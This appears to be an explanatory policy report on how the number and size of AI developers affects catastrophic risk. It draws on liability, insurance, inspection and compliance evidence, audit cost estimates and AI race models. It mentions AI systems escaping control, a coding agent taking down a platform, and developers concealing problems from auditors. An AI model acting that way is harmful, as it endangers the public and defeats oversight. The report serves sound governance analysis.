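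The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure. Each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence of causation, because companies with dirtier operations may choose to have more layers.

A big company may be unable to pay for a big enough disaster, even if it hasn't used a subsidiary to limit its liability. Akey and Appel cite claims by the Environmental Protection Agency for $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims.

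### Which AI harms a developer could pay for

Whether a firm counts as large or small depends on the harm it could cause. An oil operator with $2 million in revenue was in the top fifth in Texas, but an AI developer of that size would be tiny, and its product could do far more damage than a well. The table compares a start-up with $10 million in assets to a company with $1 trillion, using illustrative costs rather than forecasts.

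| Harm | Cost | Share the start-up could pay | Share the trillion-dollar company could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model leaks a business customer's records | $5 million | All | All |
| A coding agent shuts down a major online platform | $1 billion | 1% | All |
| A model helps someone start a pandemic | $10 trillion | 0.0001% | 10% |

In the middle row, the large company clearly has the stronger incentive to be careful, because it would have to pay for the whole accident, while the start-up could ignore 99% of the cost. For small accidents, both have enough at stake to be careful.

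Neither the large company nor the start-up could pay for a pandemic, but the large company would be willing to spend more to prevent one. Suppose a precaution cuts the annual chance of the $10 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would be worth up to $5 billion a year to the public. To protect its own assets, the large company would spend up to $500 million a year on it, only a tenth of its value to the public, and the start-up would spend up to $5,000. No developer could be sued for losing control of a model that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

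These figures overstate how much a large company could pay. A court couldn't seize $1 trillion from a company just because the stock market values it at $1 trillion. Much of that value comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and a disaster could wipe those out before any victim collected. Victims might also be unable to prove which developer's model was involved, in which case even a rich developer might expect to pay nothing.

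Large AI developers may also lack one advantage of large oil companies. In Boomhower's model, accidents at different wells are independent, so a firm with many wells can pay for an accident at one with income from the others. An AI company with a hundred products built on one model could lose the income from all of them at once.

The sale of old wells may have parallels in AI too. A large developer could leave a risky use of its model, such as giving medical advice, to start-ups that license the model and have few assets. It could also put the product in a subsidiary. If regulators then compared accident records, the start-ups would look careless and the large developer safe.

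Making the original developer share the liability would discourage this. Shavell argues that extending liability to another party reduces risk if that party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A developer can cut off a careless customer if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights. Liability could therefore affect its decision to publish them, but not much that happens afterwards.

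### What compulsory insurance would do to small developers

If AI developers had to carry $1 billion of insurance, the effect on a small developer would depend on how likely the insurer thought it was to cause an accident. At a 1% annual chance of a billion-dollar accident, the premium would be at least $10 million, which is everything the start-up in the example owns. At a 0.01% chance, it would be about $100,000, which the start-up could probably afford.

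If insurers could tell these two developers apart, the requirement would work as intended. The dangerous start-up would have to become safer, find investors who thought its product was worth the premium, or close. The premium would only reflect a risk that the public was already bearing, though some supporters of small developers would call it a barrier to entry.

If insurers couldn't tell a safer start-up from a riskier one, they might charge both a similar price, and the safer start-up might be the one to give up. Armitage makes this distinction about bonds for small oil companies, where a higher price that reflects a higher risk of bankruptcy is a sign that the market is working, but one that reflects insurers' ignorance can block useful business.

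Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) describes a state law meant to keep small oil operators from being priced out. The law creates a pool that combines their risks and gives them access to bonds. A similar pool for AI start-ups could make insurance easier to get, but it would let careless members pass their costs to careful ones unless it charged each member according to its risk.

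Requiring every developer to own a minimum amount of assets would be simpler, but Shavell points out that such a rule excludes firms indiscriminately. A chemical plant might be able to cause $2 million of harm but have an expected loss of only $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude an owner who could easily pay the $100,000. For AI, such a rule would favour large developers whether or not they were careful.

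Any of these requirements would probably reduce the number of small developers if it applied to every firm, as the bond did in Texas. A requirement that applied only above a set level of hazard would exempt most firms that only fine-tune models, but not small frontier developers.

### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Texas insurers had an easier job than AI insurers would have, because they could look at the records of thousands of operators doing similar work, and abandoned wells were common enough to count. AI disasters are too rare to provide such a record. Suppose ten frontier developers operate for five years without a catastrophe. The true risk could be close to zero, but even if each developer had a 6% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would be about a 5% chance that none occurred. The break-even premium for $1 billion of cover could therefore be anywhere from almost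 nothing to about $60 million a year. Insurers could narrow the range with safety tests and reports of near misses, but they would still rely heavily on judgement.

Insurers would also have to worry about many claims arriving at once. An insurer might cover thirty developers for $1 billion each and charge each one $10 million a year, based on a 1% chance of an accident each year. If the accidents are independent, it collects $300 million a year and pays a claim about once every three years. If all thirty developers have fine-tuned the same flawed model, it could owe $30 billion at once, which it would be unable to pay without huge reserves.

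Insurance could even make developers less careful. In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe what a firm does and charge accordingly. If they can't, an insured firm has no financial reason to take any care. He gives the example of an electricity company with $200 million in assets and $1 billion of compulsory cover. Its insurer could check whether it had installed a safety device, but would find it harder to judge how well it trained its staff. Without the insurance, the company would have some reason to be careful, because it could lose its own $200 million.

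AI insurers would face the same difficulty. They could check whether a developer kept its weights on secure machines and ran the required tests. They would find it harder to tell whether its researchers had explained away a worrying result because a release was due. Making the developer pay the first part of any loss would preserve some incentive to be careful, but a start-up couldn't pay much.

*Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances* (Shavell, 2004) finds that when insurers can't observe how much care firms take, requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets may work better than requiring them to buy insurance, even though the asset rule wrongly excludes some firms. Shavell models care that makes an accident less likely. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) covers care that makes an accident less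 harmful, and finds that it can be best to ban parties from the activity if they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Some AI precautions may be of this second kind, such as limiting how many people can use a new model before its developer understands it.

A rule that every developer must be able to pay for a $10 trillion disaster, though, would exclude even the trillion-dollar company. A government would then have to ban the activity or require specific precautions before anyone got hurt. Shavell warns that safety regulation works only as well as the regulator can judge what to require. He also suggests criminal penalties, since the threat of prison can deter a manager even when the company has no more assets to lose.

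## Compliance and the cost of oversight

A rule that requires precautions in advance reduces risk only if firms follow it, and regulators must spend money to check. A few large developers would be easier to keep safe than many small ones if small firms break rules more often, or if checking a small firm costs nearly as much as checking a large one. American workplace and pollution regulators have decades of experience with both problems.

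### Do small firms obey less?

RAND studied how often serious safety violations contributed to the deaths that OSHA investigated. In states where the federal agency enforces the rules, such violations contributed to a larger share of deaths at small sites than at large ones. In states with their own enforcement agencies, the share was about the same at every size. But small sites have several times as many deaths per worker, so even an equal share means that violations contribute to several times as many deaths per worker there. These shares don't measure how often sites comply with the rules, because investigators only saw sites where somebody had died.

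*Safety activities in small businesses* (Sinclair and Cunningham, 2014) used a 2002 telephone survey of 722 American firms with fewer than 250 workers, whether or not they'd had an accident. Owners or managers reported which of six safety activities their firm carried out, such as inspecting its own premises or covering safety in the training of new staff. Firms with 1 to 9 workers averaged 2.0 activities, those with 10 to 19 averaged 2.9, and larger ones averaged 3.4.

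Past inspections made about as much difference as size. Firms that OSHA or a state agency had inspected in the previous five years averaged 3.4 of the six activities, compared with 2.2 for the rest. Of the inspected firms, 3% did none, compared with 15% of the others. Sinclair and Cunningham found that size and inspections each predicted more activity, even after controlling for the other and for how dangerous the industry was.

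The survey can't establish that inspections caused the extra activity, and it may be a little unfair to the smallest firms, because one of the six activities was having a safety committee, which a firm of four people hardly needs. Sims analysed a similar survey from 1983 in *Hazard Abatement as a Function of Firm Size* (2008) and also found that larger firms took more precautions. But according to Sinclair and Cunningham, neither size nor past inspections mattered much in that survey once Sims controlled for managers' attitudes and how each firm was organised.

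Spending on pollution control shows a similar gap. Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, used more than 320,000 annual records from American manufacturing plants between 1974 and 2005. About 51% of plants with fewer than 50 workers reported spending nothing to run pollution controls, compared with 5% of plants with 1,000 or more.

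Some of the plants with zeros probably spent nothing, and others probably have missing figures, so the three economists estimated the effect of size in two ways. If every zero is real, the largest plants spent $1.92 more per $1,000 of output than the smallest plants in the same industry, state and year. If the zeros are missing figures, the gap is $5.49. Plants owned by multi-plant firms also spent more than similar stand-alone plants, perhaps because their owners had more assets and a bigger reputation to protect.

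Low spending doesn't prove that a plant broke the law. Many rules are less strict for small plants, and some plants may produce little pollution to begin with. Becker and colleagues conclude that lighter rules or lighter enforcement for small plants must outweigh the fixed costs that make pollution control more expensive for them.

### What an inspection achieves

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. The benefit lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no sign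 that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business.

The researchers counted insurance claims instead of using employers' own injury logs. Inspectors often make a firm keep better records, so its logs can show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace has become safer.

The study covered only firms with a single site and at least ten workers, and the average firm had 34. It therefore supports inspecting small firms, but doesn't cover the very smallest firms or large companies. The researchers also didn't have the list the agency sampled from at random, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves, which is why a Department of Labor review rates the evidence as moderate.

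The same three researchers later studied a federal programme in which OSHA used a lottery to choose among workplaces with very high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the philanthropy that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Over four years, an inspection prevented an average of 0.8 injuries that would have kept people off work, a reduction of about 4%. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. The result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, since an effect at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if inspections did nothing.

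Workplace safety inspections may do more for small sites than for large ones. RAND cites research from the 1990s in which inspections prevented a larger percentage of injuries at sites with fewer than 100 workers and had no detectable effect at sites with more than 250. They helped only when the inspector found serious violations and imposed a penalty. Inspections without a penalty had no effect on average or made things worse, perhaps because managers concluded that they had nothing to fix. This suggests that AI audits without penalties, such as those in the White House accord, may not work well either.

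### Where to send the inspectors

An agency could prevent more deaths by inspecting larger sites, RAND explains, even though small sites are more dangerous per worker and inspections may work better there. Suppose workers at an eight-person site are five times as likely to die as workers at a larger one, and an inspection cuts the risk by the same percentage at both. The small site then has as many expected deaths as a safer site with 40 workers (8 × 5), so a visit to any safer site with more than 40 workers would prevent more deaths.

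The break-even point depends on how well inspections work and how long they take. The larger site would need more than 80 workers to be the better choice if an inspection cut risk by twice the percentage at the small site as at the large one, or if an inspector could visit two small sites in the time it took to visit one large one. But part of the work is the same for every visit, so RAND expects that a site with 20 workers takes more than a fifth as long to inspect as a site with 100.

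An AI regulator with one team of evaluators could use the same calculation for harms that grow with the number of users, counting users instead of workers. It wouldn't work for a model that could help one person start a pandemic, because that danger hardly depends on how many users the developer has.

American law already keeps inspectors away from some small employers. RAND describes the exemption as covering workplaces with fewer than 11 workers, but the current version is narrower. According to OSHA, an employer must meet two conditions:

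- It has 10 or fewer employees now and has had no more than 10 at any time in the past 12 months.
- Its industry has a below-average rate of injuries and illnesses that force people to miss work, change jobs or limit what they do.

Under OSHA's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations Under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2026), inspectors don't go ahead with a routine visit if an employer meets both conditions. The first condition counts the employer's whole workforce, so an eight-person branch of a large company doesn't qualify. Inspectors can still respond to some emergencies. Safety and Health Magazine's *OSHA updates 'low-hazard' industries list* includes among these a death or the hospitalisation of two or more employees.

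ISHN's *OSHA low hazard industries to remain the same* reports that Congress has required the exemption since the mid-1970s. RAND found that death rates at exempt sites had fallen at least as much as those at larger sites, which casts some doubt on whether routine inspections would have made the exempt sites safer. But other changes could have reduced deaths at both kinds of site.

An AI version of this exemption would also need a hazard condition, since a ten-person firm could train a model to design viruses. But a regulator couldn't base that condition on years of injury statistics the way OSHA does.

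### Who pays the most to comply

Obeying the rules costs a firm money even if no inspector visits. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of their wage bills American firms spend on work that regulation requires. The study used survey data on the jobs at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014, and scored each job by how many of its tasks concerned regulation. By its most cautious measure, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory work.

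The share was highest at firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues give two main reasons. Many rules exempt small firms, so a firm takes on more duties as it grows. Once it is large enough, it can give the work to specialists and spread their salaries over a bigger business. In 14 million job advertisements, mid-sized firms also asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

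These estimates leave out payments to outside lawyers, accountants and consultants, which may matter more to small firms. They also don't separate out the one-off cost of learning the rules, which could be a serious obstacle for a new company.

The smallest community banks bear the heaviest compliance burden relative to their size. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) used ten annual surveys in which between 370 and 606 banks estimated their own compliance costs. The smallest quarter attributed 11–15.5% of their personnel costs to compliance, compared with 5.6–9.6% for the largest quarter. According to the American Banker opinion piece *Community banks need compliance relief from Washington*, compliance also accounted for half to nearly two-thirds of the smallest banks' consulting bills, more than twice the share at the largest.

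The bankers had some reason to exaggerate, since high estimates strengthen the case for lighter rules. The "largest" banks in the survey are also small by national standards (in 2024 that group started at $922 million in assets), so the figures don't show whether giant banks have even lower costs.

| Study | What it measured | Who spent the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Trebbi and colleagues | Compliance work as a share of wages, all industries | Firms with about 500 employees |
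| Siems | Compliance as a share of personnel costs, community banks | The smallest quarter of banks |
| Becker and colleagues | Pollution control as a share of output, manufacturing | Plants with 1,000 or more workers |

So mid-sized firms bear the heaviest compliance burden across the economy, but not in every industry. The difference probably depends on how far the rules exempt small firms. If every firm must file the same reports, the smallest will find it hardest to pay for them. If the law exempts the smallest, the heaviest burden may fall on firms that have just outgrown the exemption. Among the small manufacturing sites in RAND's study, those owned by mid-sized firms were also the most dangerous, but neither study tested whether this was related to compliance costs.

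High fixed costs can also reduce the number of firms. The United States had 5,338 banks in 2015 and 3,914 in 2024. Siems thinks compliance costs may have sped up this decline, though his data can't show that they caused it.

### Large firms and their regulators

A market with fewer firms needs fewer inspections, but a large firm is harder to understand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of leading AI developers. It notes that a short audit of one AI system reveals little about the company that made it, unless the company does almost nothing else. That exception might cover a start-up with a single model, but it would not cover a developer with dozens of models, some of which only its own staff can use.

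Large firms can also keep bad records. In the late 1980s OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping. Levine told Congress that very large manufacturing plants then reported injury rates more than twice as high as before. These plants had presumably been leaving out many injuries, although they could easily afford the staff to record them. But the episode also shows an advantage of regulating a few large firms, since a handful of fines seems to have changed how a whole group behaved.

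A large company can afford to contest a penalty for years, while the regulator pays its lawyers from a fixed budget and may settle for less. Small firms also get lenient treatment, because OSHA reduces their fines. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that agencies' enforcement efforts explained why compliance costs vary with firm size. That is weak evidence against the idea that regulators go easy on either group, and it doesn't show how often large firms get their penalties reduced on appeal.

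Firms may also influence the rules themselves through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Trebbi and colleagues mention capture and special deals as possible reasons for lower costs at large firms, but they didn't test either explanation.

Small firms have political influence too. Congress has protected their exemption from OSHA's routine inspections for about fifty years. Becker and colleagues describe a 1996 law that requires the Environmental Protection Agency to consult a small-business panel and consider ways to reduce the burden on small firms. So a market of many small AI developers could also end up with weak rules.

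A more specific danger of concentration is that developers could capture private auditors. Suppose developers pay for their own audits and an auditor divides its work equally among all of them. If one developer dropped it, the auditor would lose 20% of its income in a market of five developers but only 2% in a market of fifty, so publishing bad news would be less of a financial risk in the larger market. An auditor might also avoid the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit from a much richer developer.

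Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards including rules against developers shopping around for a favourable auditor and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditing firms. They also want someone other than the developer to pay for the most thorough audits, and an official body to inspect the auditors, with people from outside both industries on its board.

### Auditing 5, 50 or 500 developers

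Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit and loosely estimate their costs, stressing that the figures are very uncertain:

- **Limited.** The auditor tests one system over a few weeks or months and largely believes what the company says. This can reveal obvious dangerous abilities but not deliberate concealment. It might cost $300,000–$600,000.
- **Moderate.** The auditor spends months or longer checking documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's own tests. This can expose sloppy work and selective reporting, and might cost $1 million or more.
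- **High.** The auditor monitors the company continuously for years and can examine anything. This should catch most concealment, and might cost several million dollars a year.
- **Very high.** Several independent teams use tamper-evident records and surprise inspections to detect even determined cheating. This would also cost at least several million dollars a year.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered high-level audits very difficult and very high-level audits infeasible. They recommended limited audits for all frontier developers, with moderate audits as the goal for the most advanced.

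The table uses these figures to estimate the annual cost of auditing different numbers of developers. It assumes that each developer has one audit a year, which costs $450,000 if limited, $1 million if moderate and $5 million if high, regardless of the developer's size. The staffing estimate also assumes that all the money pays for auditors, at $300,000 a year each including overheads. The $300,000 is an illustrative figure, not a published estimate.

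| Level of audit | 5 developers | 50 developers | 500 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | $2.3 million (8 auditors) | $23 million (75) | $225 million (750) |
| Moderate | $5 million (17) | $50 million (170) | $500 million (1,700) |
| High | $25 million (83) | $250 million (830) | $2.5 billion (8,300) |

The industry as a whole could afford most of this. Moderate audits of 500 developers would cost about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion. Finding 1,700 people who understand both AI and auditing would be much harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to do some of the work, and expect automation to make some audits cheaper.

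A regulator with $50 million a year could spend $10 million on each of five developers, enough for a high-level audit if the methods existed. It could spend $1 million on each of fifty, enough for a moderate audit. With 500 developers, it would have $100,000 for each, a third of the lowest estimate for a limited audit.

If developers paid instead, the burden would fall much more heavily on small ones, and the disparity would be far greater than the one community banks face. A $1 million audit would cost a tenth of the assets of a start-up with $10 million, but only about 0.001% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

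Assuming that every audit costs the same probably exaggerates the advantage of having few developers. Suppose five large developers have ten models each and fifty small ones have one each. An auditor would have fifty models to test either way, and having fewer developers might save only on work that concerns the company as a whole. If each large developer cost five times as much to audit as a small one, moderate audits would cost $25 million for the five and $50 million for the fifty, a ratio of two instead of ten.

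Many small developers build on the same models. If 450 firms fine-tune three base models, an auditor could examine each base model once and then check only what each firm had changed. This would save less work for firms whose training added new abilities or removed safeguards, because the original audit would no longer describe their models.

Another way to save money is to audit a random sample, as California did with workplaces. A regulator could give 50 of the 500 developers a moderate audit each year for $50 million, so each would have a 10% chance of being audited. Suppose a developer can save $1 million by skipping a precaution. If the regulator were certain to audit the developer and find the omission, a fine of just over $1 million would deter it. With a 10% chance of an audit, the fine would have to exceed $10 million, which is more than the start-up in the example could pay. Random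 audits therefore work worst against firms that cannot pay large fines, unless the regulator can also shut them down or prosecute their managers.

Matching the audit to the hazard would save more. Suppose 5 of the 500 developers are at the frontier and get moderate audits, 45 are close behind and get limited ones, and the other 450 do low-hazard work and get a $10,000 check of what they are building. The total would be about $30 million a year, well below both the $500 million for moderate audits of everyone and the $84 million upper estimate for IFP's proposed federal programme. But the $10,000 check would have to be good enough to identify a developer that belonged in a more dangerous group.

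## Whether more competitors make each one less careful

A developer with more rivals may skip more precautions, though an audit may find some of the ones it skipped. If so, each new entrant makes a crowded market more dangerous, both because it could fail itself and because it makes the others more likely to fail. Nobody can test this on real AI catastrophes, so most of the evidence comes from game theory. Economists write down what each developer wants, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would change on its own.

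### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, and later models still build on it. Each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

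How much a team gains by cutting safety depends on how widely ability varies between teams. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If ability runs from 0 to 5, the score still depends mostly on ability, but if it runs from 0 to 2, that point equals half the range. The teams' choices also depend on their "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

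The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, in two races. In the "fierce" race, abilities run from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1. In the "mild" race, abilities run from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Fierce race, 2 teams | Fierce race, 5 teams | Mild race, 2 teams | Mild race, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
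| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, but in a mild race where each team knows only its own ability, five teams are safer than two. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that race, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

The race tends to be more dangerous when teams know more about abilities. When everyone's ability is public, the leading team needs only enough of an advantage to beat the runner-up, so it takes large risks when the two are close. Frontier developers publish test scores and can try one another's products, so they are probably closest to the bottom row, where extra teams always add risk. But they also have unreleased models that their rivals can't see.

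### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a new team brings its own talent and takes nothing from the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed, so their finding that markets with more developers shift towards speed doesn't depend on extra chips or staff. Their model is closer to comparing three large developers with thirty small ones that have the same total resources.

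The three economists also find that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, the race makes AGI so dangerous that reaching it has a negative expected value even for the winner, but firms keep racing.

Suppose that AGI would be worth $1 trillion to the winning firm if there were no catastrophe, that a catastrophe would cost any firm $2 trillion, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The winner's expected result is a loss of $0.2 trillion (60% of $1 trillion minus 40% of $2 trillion). A firm with no rivals would therefore not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm would rather win than stay out, because staying out leaves it with the same risk of catastrophe and no chance of the $1 trillion, for an expected loss of $0.8 trillion.

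Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school. It could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. The critical size is also where giving each firm more resources switches from reducing the risk to increasing it. In the real market, that point depends on how large the prize and the danger are, and nobody has measured either.

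*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two firms and finds a "suicide region", in which firms invest and release as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. Merging thirty developers into two might therefore not prevent such a race. The paper also finds that well-designed liability could deter an unsafe release even when the worst outcome is extinction, after which nobody could sue. The same flaw in a model could also cause a smaller disaster whose survivors could sue, so a developer that fears paying damages has a reason to fix it.

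### What a month of delay is worth

Gan quantifies the pressure to hurry by modeling a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

Slower developers know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months with dangerous models in use. In Gan's main case the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, so delay reduces the risk. He measures the danger by cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A developer keeps speeding up until one more month of delay would cut this total by more than:

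Nr + k(N − 1)s

Here N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much a developer loses by receiving its rewards a month later. The reward for arriving early, k, is how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, market leadership. The prize's share of the industry's total value is s.

The formula contains N times r because a developer bears all of the loss from its own delay but only one Nth of the danger that the delay removes. The rest of the formula accounts for the developer's fear of losing the prize to its N − 1 rivals. With three developers, Gan sets r at 0.25%, k at 7.5% and s at one half. The hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month.

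Under a common rule, all developers slow down together and none falls behind, so the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%. Three racing developers therefore reject many delays that they would all prefer to accept together.

| Developers | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
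| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The third developer adds 22 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and the fourth adds only 6. A fifth adds no further risk, because with four developers, 5% already goes to safety and they spend all they can on capability research.

### Assumptions and results

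The 75% for three developers is an assumption. Gan took that figure, the three companies and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also judged that outside assessments and a government cap on risk would reduce the 75% to about 40%, and Gan used the 40% to set how quickly safety research reduces risk.

He assumed values for the discount rate and the size of the prize, and assumed that three developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. He then chose the value of k that would make them spend exactly that share. So the model shows how far the risk would move from 75% if the number of developers or the rules changed, but not that three developers would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe.

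The results for two and four developers depend on these inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69. No value of k can make three developers race at the assumed speed if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or if a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months.

The 81% for four developers is hard to take literally, because it leaves no computing power for customers. Gan's developers can do without customers because the model leaves out the income from serving them. Real developers rely on that income to pay for their chips, which would probably limit how much computing power they could shift into research.

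Changing k, the reward for speed, affects the risk about as much as changing the number of developers. With three developers, halving k lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing one developer achieves. Doubling k raises the chance to 81%, the same as adding a developer. If arriving early had no effect on who won, the three would slow down on their own until the chance fell to 12%. A government might therefore reduce racing without reducing the number of developers, by making it easier for customers to switch to a product that arrives later.

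### When each developer adds its own danger

Gan's main case assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers, so adding a fourth developer reduces the danger from each of the other three. This isolates the effect of rivalry, but a real fourth developer would train its own models with their own flaws, which could add to the total danger.

Gan also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, equal to a third of the original total. The formula then gives a hurdle of 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. As the number of developers rises above three, each becomes slightly more careful. The prize stays the same size, but each new developer adds a business that a catastrophe would destroy, so a chance at the prize matters less compared with what the developers already have.

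More competitors can make each one more careful, but the total risk still rises with every developer added, at least up to five, because there are more dangerous projects.

Which version is more realistic depends on where the danger comes from. If each training run can go wrong in its own way, another frontier developer adds danger even if it's as careful as the rest. If the danger appears when the first developer reaches a certain level of capability, a developer that reaches it later adds much less danger.

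### A common pace and open publication

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6% only if developers spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on capability research and the takeoff lasts nearly six years instead of 18 months. If the rule can delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best common pace leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, only slightly better than the 53% Gan finds for two developers racing without any rule.

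Requiring more safety work without limiting speed achieves less. If all three developers must spend 25% of their computing power on safety, they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. This probably exaggerates how much they would speed up, since they would again have to abandon all their customers. Even so, the result suggests that safety audits, such as those in the White House accord, would do little to slow the race.

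One developer acting alone also achieves much less than a rule for all three. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their model, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Gan finds that rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and that if the prize is small enough, they may react to one developer's modest restraint by speeding up.

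In Gan's model, open publication could slow developers as much as a common rule would, without anyone forcing them to slow down. If every developer immediately published all its findings about capabilities, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no reward for hurrying. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, so the developer would have to consider all the danger its research created instead of only a third of it.

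Real publication falls well short of this. A developer that releases an AI's weights six months after training it has had a six-month head start, and it may keep its best methods secret. Foreign rivals can read the findings too. The model also covers only loss of control, not the harm people might cause using published findings.

### Seeing rivals stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so", and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. At low levels of danger, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does. At higher levels, it wants to stop only if its rival also stops.

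If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, their race has a limit. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. The argument also works for more than two firms, because when one stops, the rest do too, although adding firms could move the limit.

But if news travels slowly enough, both firms may continue until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. Faster news can make things worse at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

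Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but their model deals with a different kind of information from this one. In their model, a team that knows a rival's ability can work out how much safety it must give up to win, whereas here a firm that sees a rival stop learns that it can stop too. Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels only once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint.

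In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can pause and start again. They find that faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but that the firms may still race even if safety research can advance almost as fast as capabilities.

### When rivalry produces caution

Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a new AI system now or test it first. A firm that releases first gets a bigger market share. An early release also reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't.

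Sometimes both firms release too early. This is more likely when being first is very valuable and when their systems are alike. If one firm's system turns out to be safe, a similar system at the rival firm probably will too, so the firm will have a strong competitor to get ahead of.

Competition can also make firms too cautious when their systems are alike but testing reveals little. Each firm would then prefer to let the other release first and find out whether the technology is safe. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome in the model shifts from premature releases to too few early ones. When the risk is very high, neither firm releases early, which is also what they would choose together.

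"Too few" here means fewer than would maximise the firms' combined profits. If an unsafe system would do enormous harm to the public, society may be better off when both firms wait, so this kind of free-riding could make people safer. Firms in the model can also undo an unsafe release, which a real developer can't do once it has published an AI system's weights or lost control of the system.

In Tsoy's model, competition makes businesses that use AI spend more on safety, because a firm with a safer chatbot pays for fewer accidents and can take customers from its competitors. Gan's developers also want to take business from their rivals, but this makes them hurry. The effect of competition therefore depends partly on whether customers reward safety or speed.

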